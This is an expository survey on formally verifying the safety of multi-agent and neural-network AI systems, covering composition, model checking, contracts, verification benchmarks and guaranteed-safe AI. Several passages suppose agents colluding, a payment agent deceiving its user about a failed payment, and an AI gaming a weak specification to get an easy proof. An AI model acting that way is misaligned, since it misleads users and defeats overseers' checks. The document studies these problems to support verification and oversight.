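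Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can also take very long because there may be so many. If a forbidden result needs 30 ingredients and each comes from either of two tools, there are 2³⁰ minimal sets of tools, over a billion. Spera's hardness argument uses the special case of listing every minimal set that contains at least one member of each of several groups. The best known method for checking whether such a list is complete takes somewhat more than polynomial time. According to *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (2024), this suggests that the problem is probably not coNP-complete. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (2026) gives a matching kind of lower bound under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles. Spera suggests computing the list once and looking up each new team in it, but a single closure calculation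 gives the same answer.

The model cautiously assumes that agents do everything they have the means to do and never lose a capability. But it only accounts for combinations in its list of rules, so if nobody has noticed that two tools combine into a dangerous third, the calculation will classify a team that holds both as safe.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 recorded runs of multi-tool tasks from two public datasets and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them (42.6%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, where they were already labelled. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench runs by hand, and their labels agreed well.

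This figure includes harmless joint dependencies, so it does not measure how often tools combine dangerously. Booking a trip, for example, may require both a flight search and a payment tool. Spera says that the figure is not evidence of any actual safety incident, that the automatic rule may systematically count too many or too few dependencies, and that one team processed both datasets in the same way. He planned to repeat the study on two more datasets but had no results from them yet.

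Spera also works for Minerva CQ, which sells AI software for customer service. He developed the framework for that use, so he has a commercial interest in it. He presents the result as the first formal proof that safety fails to compose when capabilities have joint preconditions. The three-capability example is correct, but the general idea is old. Cliff Jones published a method for verifying programs that interfere with one another in 1983, and Spera acknowledges that the link between his rules and Horn clauses, a standard form of logic, is long established.

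### Passing the same test is not enough

The closure model requires somebody to know every agent's capabilities, but companies that build agents separately often keep their designs secret. A regulator might instead publish reference agents and require every new agent to work safely with them. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already does something similar by requiring a system to respond safely to a scripted set of manoeuvres by other cars.

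Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, show how agents that each pass a safety test can be unsafe together. In their simplest example, the agents are points in a plane, and a group is safe if no two points are more than a fixed distance apart, say one metre. The regulator publishes one reference point to test against. One developer places a point a metre to its east, and another places one a metre to its west. Both pass because each is within a metre of the reference point, but they are two metres from each other, so the pair is unsafe.

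A stricter test would admit only "future-proof" agents. An agent is future-proof if adding it to any safe group that contains the reference agents leaves the group safe. Future-proof agents are always safe together, because we can add them to the reference group one at a time and the group stays safe after each addition.

With a single reference point, the only future-proof position is that point itself, since any other position is too far from some point that passes on the opposite side. Surprisingly, adding reference points makes *more* positions future-proof. The calculation is easiest on a line, with one reference point at 0 and a second to its right:

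| Second reference point | Positions that pass the simple test | Future-proof positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | 0 only |
| 0.4 | −0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A future-proof point must be within a metre of every position that passes the simple test. As the second reference point moves away, fewer positions pass, so this condition becomes easier to meet. The two tests agree in the last row.

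Li and colleagues proved that this holds in general. They showed that an agent is future-proof exactly when it belongs to all of the largest possible safe groups that contain the reference agents. Each such group follows its own convention, such as driving on the left or on the right. A new reference agent rules out some conventions, and the remaining groups have more members in common.

The second example is a line of cars travelling at 20 metres per second with gaps of 20 metres. The reference car brakes at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Car A brakes equally hard but takes 0.9 seconds to react. Car B also takes 0.9 seconds but brakes at 8 m/s². Each car is safe both in front of and behind the reference car. But when A follows B, B stops in 25 metres, which leaves A 45 metres including the gap. A needs 58 metres, so it hits B. Future-proof cars must brake no harder than the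 hardest-braking reference car. They must also either stop within the longest stopping distance of any reference car or be able to follow the strongest braker that could exist.

Conventions are harder to see in the third example, a simulated warehouse with 256 robot designs that differ only in which nearby squares make them give way. Only 38 of the designs worked safely with copies of themselves. The largest group of designs that all worked safely together had five members, and most groups that could not take another design without becoming unsafe were pairs. A robot that gives way to the left and one that gives way to the right will eventually collide. The results come from simulated runs on three maps, so they do not prove that the five designs are safe elsewhere.

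Which designs were future-proof depended heavily on the choice of reference agents. When the only reference was one member of the group of five, no other design was future-proof. Adding a second member made either two designs or all five future-proof, depending on which one the regulator added.

Applying the stricter test requires knowing which designs are possible, including ones nobody has built. A certificate can also lapse, because a new kind of agent can shrink the set of designs that are future-proof for the same reference agents but can never enlarge it. The test also has to record enough detail to tell designs apart. For cars, measuring the smallest gap in three experiments reveals a car's reaction time and braking strength. In the warehouse, the simulator recorded only whether robots collided or ran out of time, so all designs that passed with the reference agents looked the same.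 A test that never admits a bad design then has to reject all of these designs, unless the reference agents already settle the convention.

Two numbers are enough to describe how a car brakes. Nobody has a comparable description of all the language-model agents that companies might build, so it is hard to see how a regulator could apply the stricter test to them. A regulator could still apply the simpler test, but it gives no guarantee about how agents that pass it will behave together.

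### The cost of checking agents together

If verifying each agent separately can't show that the group is safe, the direct alternative is to verify the group as a whole. The number of joint states is the product of the number of states each agent has. Ten agents with 1,000 states each have 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ joint states, about as many as a program with 100 bits of memory and far too many to search one by one. An eleventh such agent would multiply that number by 1,000.

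Model checkers can often avoid such a search by treating large sets of states together, but every method has limits. When a single model's states are listed explicitly, checking a temporal-logic formula takes time polynomial in the number of states. When a system is described as several components running in parallel, Dantas and colleagues report that the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. Problems in this class can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but most experts believe the hardest take exponential time.

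Many simple agents, each trivial to check on its own, can together act as a computer's memory. A hundred agents with two states each can store 100 bits, and a system that counts through all the possible values may take 2¹⁰⁰ steps to reach a forbidden state.

### What a group of agents can force

Some questions about groups go beyond whether a bad state is reachable. A company may want to know whether two agents could *ensure* an unapproved payment if they cooperated, whatever everyone else did. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a language for such questions. The formula

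⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ

means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do. "Agents 1 and 2 cannot force an unapproved payment" is then

¬⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F(unapproved payment)

where F stands for "eventually". This is weaker than saying that no unapproved payment will ever happen, since the agents might still bring one about by luck. The formula ⟨⟨monitor⟩⟩G(¬unapproved payment), on the other hand, states that the monitor can prevent all such payments, even if every other agent works against it.

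When every agent can see the whole state of the system, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the number of *joint* states, but there can be 10³⁰ of them. Real agents usually see only part of the state. Checking the formula is still decidable if they have no memory and choose each action based only on what they currently see. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to guess a strategy, delete every transition that the strategy never uses, and check what remains with ordinary model checking.

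Practical tools usually read a compact description of a system instead of a full list of its states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that for agents without memory, verification from such descriptions is complete for the complexity class P^NEXP, correcting an earlier published result that had put the complexity too low. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, regardless of any unproved assumption.

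If the agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, no procedure can decide every ATL model-checking problem. Researchers had cited this result for years before *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published proof. The proof turns any Turing machine into a game with three agents and finitely many states. Agents 1 and 2 can keep the game out of an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. A general verifier for ATL under these conditions would therefore solve the halting problem.

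Dima and Ţiplea spread the machine's unlimited tape across the game's runs, the different ways the game can unfold, because its finitely many states cannot hold the tape. The third agent's choices determine whether a run follows a particular square of the tape or the border between two squares. Some neighbouring runs look the same to agent 1, and others look the same to agent 2. Each agent has to act the same way in runs it cannot tell apart.

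Suppose the machine's head moves one square to the right. In the run that follows the head's old square, agent 1 must choose the action for this move or the game enters the error state. The run for the border between that square and the next looks the same to agent 1, so it chooses the same action there. Agent 2 must then respond with the matching action at the border. The run for the next square looks the same to agent 2, so it takes the same action there, which puts the head on that square. In this way the agents carry out the machine's whole computation, although neither sees the tape.

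Dantas and colleagues call this the realistic case for language-model agents, which cannot observe each other's internal reasoning. They are right about partial information, but the theorem also assumes unlimited memory, and real agents have limited context and storage. The theorem also concerns whether *some* winning strategy exists. If the agents' programs are fixed and their memory is finite, whether they will reach a forbidden state is decidable by search, with the amount of computation described above. The undecidability matters most when a company wants to rule out every possible form of collusion, including strategies that nobody has programmed.

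Few researchers have tried these methods on language-model agents. The survey by Dantas and colleagues includes only two studies that verify systems of several agents. Both merge the whole system into one automaton, and neither uses ATL.

### Ordering agents by what they know

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017) proved in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the strategic question becomes decidable again if the agents form a hierarchy in which each one sees everything that the agents below it see. The order of the hierarchy may change during a run. This condition rules out the game that simulates a Turing machine, because each of its two cooperating agents sees something that the other does not.

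The procedure's worst-case running time is "nonelementary", which means that it eventually exceeds 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every other tower of exponentials with a fixed height. The theorem therefore shows that a procedure exists, but not that anyone can run it on a large system. Berthon and colleagues list two other decidable cases: agents with limited memory and teams whose members share everything they observe.

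In a hierarchy of agents from different companies, one company's agent could see everything another's sees. A buyer might accept this for an auditing agent that reads all the logs of its payment agents, but two rival suppliers with private price lists would not. If each supplier hides its prices from the other, neither agent sees everything the other sees, so the two cannot form a hierarchy.

### Contracts between agents

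Engineers can avoid building the joint model by using assume-guarantee contracts. Each agent's contract states what the agent assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, a refund agent assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation data and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. Engineers verify each agent against its contract and check that the other agents' guarantees satisfy its assumptions.

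Checking each agent separately can greatly reduce the number of states to cover. Suppose each of our ten agents has 1,000 states, and a model with 100 states captures everything it needs to assume about the others. The ten checks then cover at most 10 × 1,000 × 100 joint states, or one million instead of 10³⁰. But somebody has to find assumptions simple enough to check and strong enough for the proof.

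In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent relies on all the others to keep their obligations. This circular reliance can work for safety properties if we prove that each agent keeps its obligation at every step as long as the others have kept theirs at all earlier steps. The first agent to break an obligation would have to do so after all the others had kept theirs, and the proof for that agent rules this out. The same reasoning fails for liveness. If one agent promises to pay after delivery and the other promises to deliver after payment, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

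A contract also doesn't cover what happens when its assumption is false, for example when the authorisation data is forged. Changes to one part of a system can therefore affect proofs about other parts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how engineers could trace such effects. If a payment provider changes its access policy, they find the contracts whose proofs depend on that policy. They can reuse the proofs for individual modules, but they have to check again that the modules are compatible, because compatibility depends on the combination.

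Independently built agents would need a common set of contracts, and their developers would have to show that each agent keeps its own. Li and colleagues object that somebody has to choose the convention in advance, which can exclude good designs that follow another one. Participants already in the system, such as human drivers, were also not designed to follow the contracts. It is usually infeasible to prove that a language model keeps a contract, so an agent based on one would need a monitor to enforce it.

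### Fixed protocols for messages

A protocol restricts only the messages that agents exchange. Designers write a global protocol, which specifies who sends what to whom and in which order, and then derive each agent's part from it, a step called projection. If the protocol is well designed and every agent follows its part, the group cannot deadlock, which would leave agents waiting for one another forever.

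Not every global protocol can be split in this way, as *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) explains. A common problem is a choice that is not communicated to every participant who needs it. If a manager decides whether to pay or refuse and nobody tells the bookkeeping agent, that agent cannot determine which message to expect. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) solves this with a language in which one participant makes each choice and announces the result. Every protocol in this language can be split correctly and is free of deadlock, even if a program generates it during the run.

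Whether agents work together correctly also depends on how their messages are delivered. For example, a protocol may require a payment agent to read an approval from the manager and then an invoice from the supplier. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) shows that a protocol of this shape works if each sender has its own queue, since the payment agent can read the manager's queue first. If the agent must instead read one shared mailbox in order, the invoice may arrive first and block the approval behind it, leaving the agent waiting forever even after the approval arrives. A correct proof may therefore not apply to a deployed system if it leaves out how messages are delivered.

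Protocols require less of independent developers than contracts do, so their guarantees are more limited. The developers need to agree on the messages, their order and the delivery method, but they can keep their models and prompts secret. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* treats the coordination of the agents separately from the language models, so its proof covers the order of the messages but not their content. A manager's agent can misread an invoice and approve a fraudulent payment while still following the protocol.

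*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software for agents that negotiate over A2A, an open standard for messages between agents from different vendors. The software checks individual messages against fixed rules while the agents run and repairs any that break the rules. It is fast enough for live use, but it checks only the conversations that take place, so it does not prove how the agents would behave in others.

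## What verification tools have proved about programs and neural networks

A contract between agents is useful only if somebody can prove that each agent meets its terms. Researchers have been able to prove this since the 2000s for agents that choose their actions by explicit rules. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes three cases: a robot that searches rubble for survivors, a satellite that must stay on a set path, and an unmanned aircraft.

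### Agents with readable rules

All three machines have the same layers. The hardware senses and moves, a control system such as an autopilot handles continuous motion, and a small program at the top makes choices, such as where to go or what to do about a fault. Fisher and colleagues wrote this program in GWENDOLEN, a language for agents with explicit beliefs and intentions, and checked it with the model checker AJPF. A "belief" is a statement stored in the program's memory. Under a typical rule, an agent that has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

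Two features of this design make a proof feasible. First, the control system usually sends the decision program yes-or-no reports of whether a sensor reading has crossed a threshold, rather than the raw reading, so AJPF can try every combination. Ten reports give 1,024 combinations at each decision, while the underlying speeds and distances have far too many values to list. Second, the agent's memory stores beliefs and goals as separate labelled items, which a neural network's weights do not contain, so the checker can test why the agent chose an action as well as which action it chose.

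For the aircraft, Fisher and colleagues translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air into logic and proved that the decision program follows them:

- If it believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that it is heading to the right.
- If it believes that it is turning to navigate near an aerodrome, and has no instruction to the contrary, it does not believe that it is heading right.
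- If it believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi.

In ordinary English, the first two rules could clash when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, but the formal version of the second rule covers only turns made for navigation. Fisher and colleagues report that this kind of work can expose inconsistencies in the rules.

They proved that once the satellite believes it has left its path, it forms an intention to return. They could not prove that it always stays on the path, because gas venting from a broken fuel line can knock it off. Failed proof attempts also uncovered bugs. For example, if a request to move elsewhere arrived during a correction, the satellite would try to go to two places at once.

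The agent's beliefs can still be false. The rescue robot provably leaves an area only when it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty, but a survivor under the rubble may be invisible to its sensors. Fisher and colleagues defend this limit by comparing the agent to a competent pilot, whom we judge by whether they made the safest decision they could with the information they had. Engineers have to establish separately how accurate the agent's beliefs are. The work also leaves out most planning and learning, so the proofs do not cover an agent that writes new rules for itself.

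Checking even these small programs took a lot of computation. In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues called their system "relatively slow" and reported that its performance was still not high with larger numbers of agents.

### The price of a verified program

Theorem proving can handle larger programs, but it needs experts. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages memory and keeps other programs apart). Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Among other things, this rules out buffer overflows, which attackers commonly use to take over computers.

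The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and its proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, although 9 of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take about 6 person-years.

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The theorem still covers only the kernel, so a payment agent running on seL4 could pay a fraudster without violating any part of the kernel's specification.

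A verified system can still have bugs in the parts its proofs rely on but do not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems that coordinate several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems of this kind. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

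### How a proof about a neural network works

For a trained network, verifiers have to reason from the weights. Suppose a network takes one number x between −1 and 1 and has two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

We want to prove that the output y never exceeds 0.6. Constraint solving does this by considering each unit as either off (output 0) or on (output equal to its input). In each case the whole network becomes a simple linear formula:

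| h₁ | h₂ | Possible values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | | |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the requirement holds. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. A network with 300 units, which is tiny by modern standards, can produce up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

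Bound propagation avoids listing the cases. The crudest version works out a range for each unit in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This is true but too weak to prove the requirement, because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x. A better version bounds each unit by a straight line in x. For every x between −1 and 1,

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≥ (2x − 1)/4

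When we subtract the second from the first, x cancels and we get y ≤ 0.75. That is closer, but still above 0.6.

The last step is branching, which splits the problem on one unit and computes new bounds for each half. If h₁ is off, then y = −h₂, which is at most 0. If h₁ is on, then h₁ = x, and the line h₂ ≥ (2x − 1)/2 gives y ≤ 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so one split completes the proof. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds with branching and process many branches at once on a graphics processor.

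No method of this kind can be fast on every network unless P equals NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The idea is to build a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a true-or-false variable. For a clause such as "A or B or not C", one ReLU unit can compute

ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

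which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable can detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these penalties zero is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that could always tell quickly whether such an input exists would solve every puzzle of this type quickly.

Reluplex was a constraint solver tested mainly on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Checking a property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

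### What the tools can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The main track's winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a machine with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

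These are its results on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Requirement | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves a safe region | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
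| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small image changes do not change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small image changes do not change the label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small image changes do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The most ambitious claims concern the smallest networks. In the controller benchmark, a network defines a region of safe states, and the verifier must show that the system can never leave that region once inside. The proof that the payment agent was correct used the same kind of invariant, but here the world model must be the equations of motion. These systems have two to six state variables. The VGG-16 result involves a network tens of thousands of times larger, but each proof covers only slight changes to one image. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since another benchmark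 includes a network with 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and only two inputs.

The sentence classifier is the closest of these to a language-model agent. One version has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another screens medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all of their number lists, and asked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right class. In 61% of the boxes it misclassifies at least one point, although that point need not correspond to any real sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a rewording the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

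Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One set of networks in the competition classifies small photographs, and the verifier checks whether the label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 2/255, which a person would hardly notice. The most accurate of these networks labels 85% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% that the label is correct and stays the same. A narrower network labels 84% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 66%. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57% and the provable share to about 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the checks on these networks timed out.

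Verifiers are programs too, and they can give wrong results. Eight of the 13 tools returned an incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such failures. The winner had one, on a benchmark its own team had designed with hard-to-find counterexamples.

A verdict of "proved" in the competition is also weaker than a theorem, because the organisers counted it as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, only searches for violations and reports that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes this as unsound, but it still scored full marks on two benchmarks. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Nobody refuted ACT's other verdicts, but it had made ten errors elsewhere. Even a valid proof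 may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers while computers round them.

### From robustness to deception

Most of the image properties in the competition are forms of local robustness. For a given input x and a small distance ε, the requirement is:

for every x′ within ε of x, the network gives x′ the same label as x

This statement refers only to the network's numerical inputs and outputs, so the verifier can check it without information about what the picture shows. Proving the statement does not establish that the label is correct.

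People who worry about AI agents want guarantees of a different kind, such as "the agent never deceives its user". Suppose a payment agent writes "the invoice has been paid" when the payment has failed. A faulty bank report may have misled the agent, or the agent may have internal information that the payment failed and write the sentence to avoid a complaint. The input and output can be identical in both cases, so no rule about inputs and outputs can distinguish the mistake from the deception. A definition of deception would have to refer to what the model represents internally, what the user will conclude, and whether the model produced the sentence to bring about that conclusion. Nobody has a formal definition of these things that a verifier could apply to a large network's weights.

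A company can verify a narrower rule, such as "never write 'paid' when the ledger shows 'unpaid'", which is a precise statement about inputs and outputs if the ledger is part of the input. But the agent could still mislead the user with a true sentence. For example, it could say that it has sent the invoice for approval without mentioning that the only approver has left the company.

Network size is a separate obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard verifiers must hold a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one graphics processor. They adapt methods for training large models across several processors, which eases the memory limit but does not tighten the bounds.

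Language models also have no natural equivalent of a "slightly different picture". Checking every possible text is impossible, so a proof is feasible only if the allowed inputs have a compact description, such as a grammar, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. Limiting how fast the model's output can change with its input does not solve the problem either. These limits loosen with each layer, and enforcing them prevents the sharp switches of attention that a model needs to follow an exact procedure.

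### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Understanding how a network works could make proofs about it shorter, just as the payment agent's invariant came from knowing why the agent works. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of K numbers, and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

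A network that takes K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This is a valid proof, but its length grows exponentially with K. Another approach uses the way the network does the task, which is to give most of its attention to the largest number and copy that number to the output. A proof can then bound how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away and how much this could affect the output, without running every combination.

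Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and checked that they carried over to 151 separately trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and usually gave weaker guarantees. More faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was noise, meaning the small deviations from the neat mechanism in each weight matrix. A proof has to cover the worst possible way these deviations could combine.

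In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These tasks have exact right answers, and people have fully worked out how the networks solve them, but neither is true of a language model's general behaviour.

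For language models, researchers usually study a stand-in, a second network trained to imitate one layer of the model using a small number of active units, each of which people can label with a topic. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether these labels remain reliable when a sentence is reworded. In one example, the stand-in's strongest units for a sentence indicated "cultivating a pathogen". After a synonym replacement, they indicated "workplace culture", so a safety auditor who relied on the labels would have let the request through.

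Ladner and Althoff then used a neural-network verifier to bound how far the stand-in's output can differ from that of the layer it imitates, for every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings. On GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bounds were larger for later layers. Attacks also found large differences in those layers, so the larger bounds were not due only to a weak verifier. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest units were proven to remain among the strongest after rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. Its predicted next word changed for 21% of the rewordings that replaced a single word.

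Each of these proofs covers one layer. Existing verifiers cannot track the set of possible inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region for each layer from sample inputs to that layer. If some rewording produces a value outside that region, the guarantee does not apply.

### Proofs written by AI

If expert labour is the main obstacle to verification, AI may remove much of it. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a small checker can reject any invalid step. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured progress in "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it.

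The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. General-purpose models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of them to be written out. The tasks also differ between languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable. On an older Dafny test, where models only add the missing proof hints to an existing program, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results date from September 2025, and today's models are much stronger. But most of the tasks are small programs, so a high score does not show that a model could verify something like seL4.

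AI can also write the verifiers. The runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026 was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. α,β-CROWN, by contrast, builds on research papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. Its code comes with no proof that it is correct, so the evidence for its soundness is that no other tool has refuted its verdicts. The competition's organisers, who include Bak, hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property a tool reports as true, so that users would not need to trust the verifier.

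Better provers will not help with every network. If NP and coNP differ, as most experts believe, some true statements about ReLU networks have no short proof for any AI to find, although false ones always have a short counterexample, a single input. This limit is a worst-case result, and useful properties of real networks may well have short proofs that people have not yet found. An AI that could explain a network's mechanism in detail might find them, as Gross and colleagues did by hand for a very small network.

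Someone still has to state the theorem, and an easy proof of the wrong theorem is of little use. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI looking for the easiest proof could well produce it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

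This omission is easy to spot because everyone agrees on what sorting means. For seL4, the formal specification ran to nearly 5,000 lines, and people had to judge whether it described the kernel they wanted. AI can help by drafting specifications and generating strange programs that satisfy them, which shows the developer what a draft permits. The developer still has to decide which of those programs are unacceptable. No one has yet drafted a specification for "never deceives its user" that could be tested this way.

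## The dispute over proofs about the physical world

A company that wanted to prove its agent never pays a fraudster would need a theorem about people and banks as well as code. Some researchers want proofs this broad for far more dangerous AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at any task.

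Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that no intelligence, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A small program can also check an AI's proofs, as in Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code. The checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the method from software to machines that act in the world, so that people could let an untrusted AI propose an action, provided it also proves the action safe.

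One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Under their plan, the design program would release only designs that it could prove safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine, the drones and the chips that run the AI would also need a safety proof to run. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. They expect that most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs.

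All this depends on the claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Critics mostly dispute this claim rather than the logic.

### Grades of guarantee

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, which sets a more flexible standard. Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs in the model, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

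They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
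| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties. 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised | 4–5: automated searches for failures. 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known coverage after a finite time. 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

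A "sound" simplification at level 4 must include everything the real system can do, though it may also allow behaviour that the real system never shows. Level 5 is less ambitious than it sounds. For example, the rule "send no payment order without a signed approval" concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, so proving that the program follows it requires no model of banks or suppliers.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high grade on one component does not make up for a low grade on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is rigorous, but nobody understands the simulator it describes.

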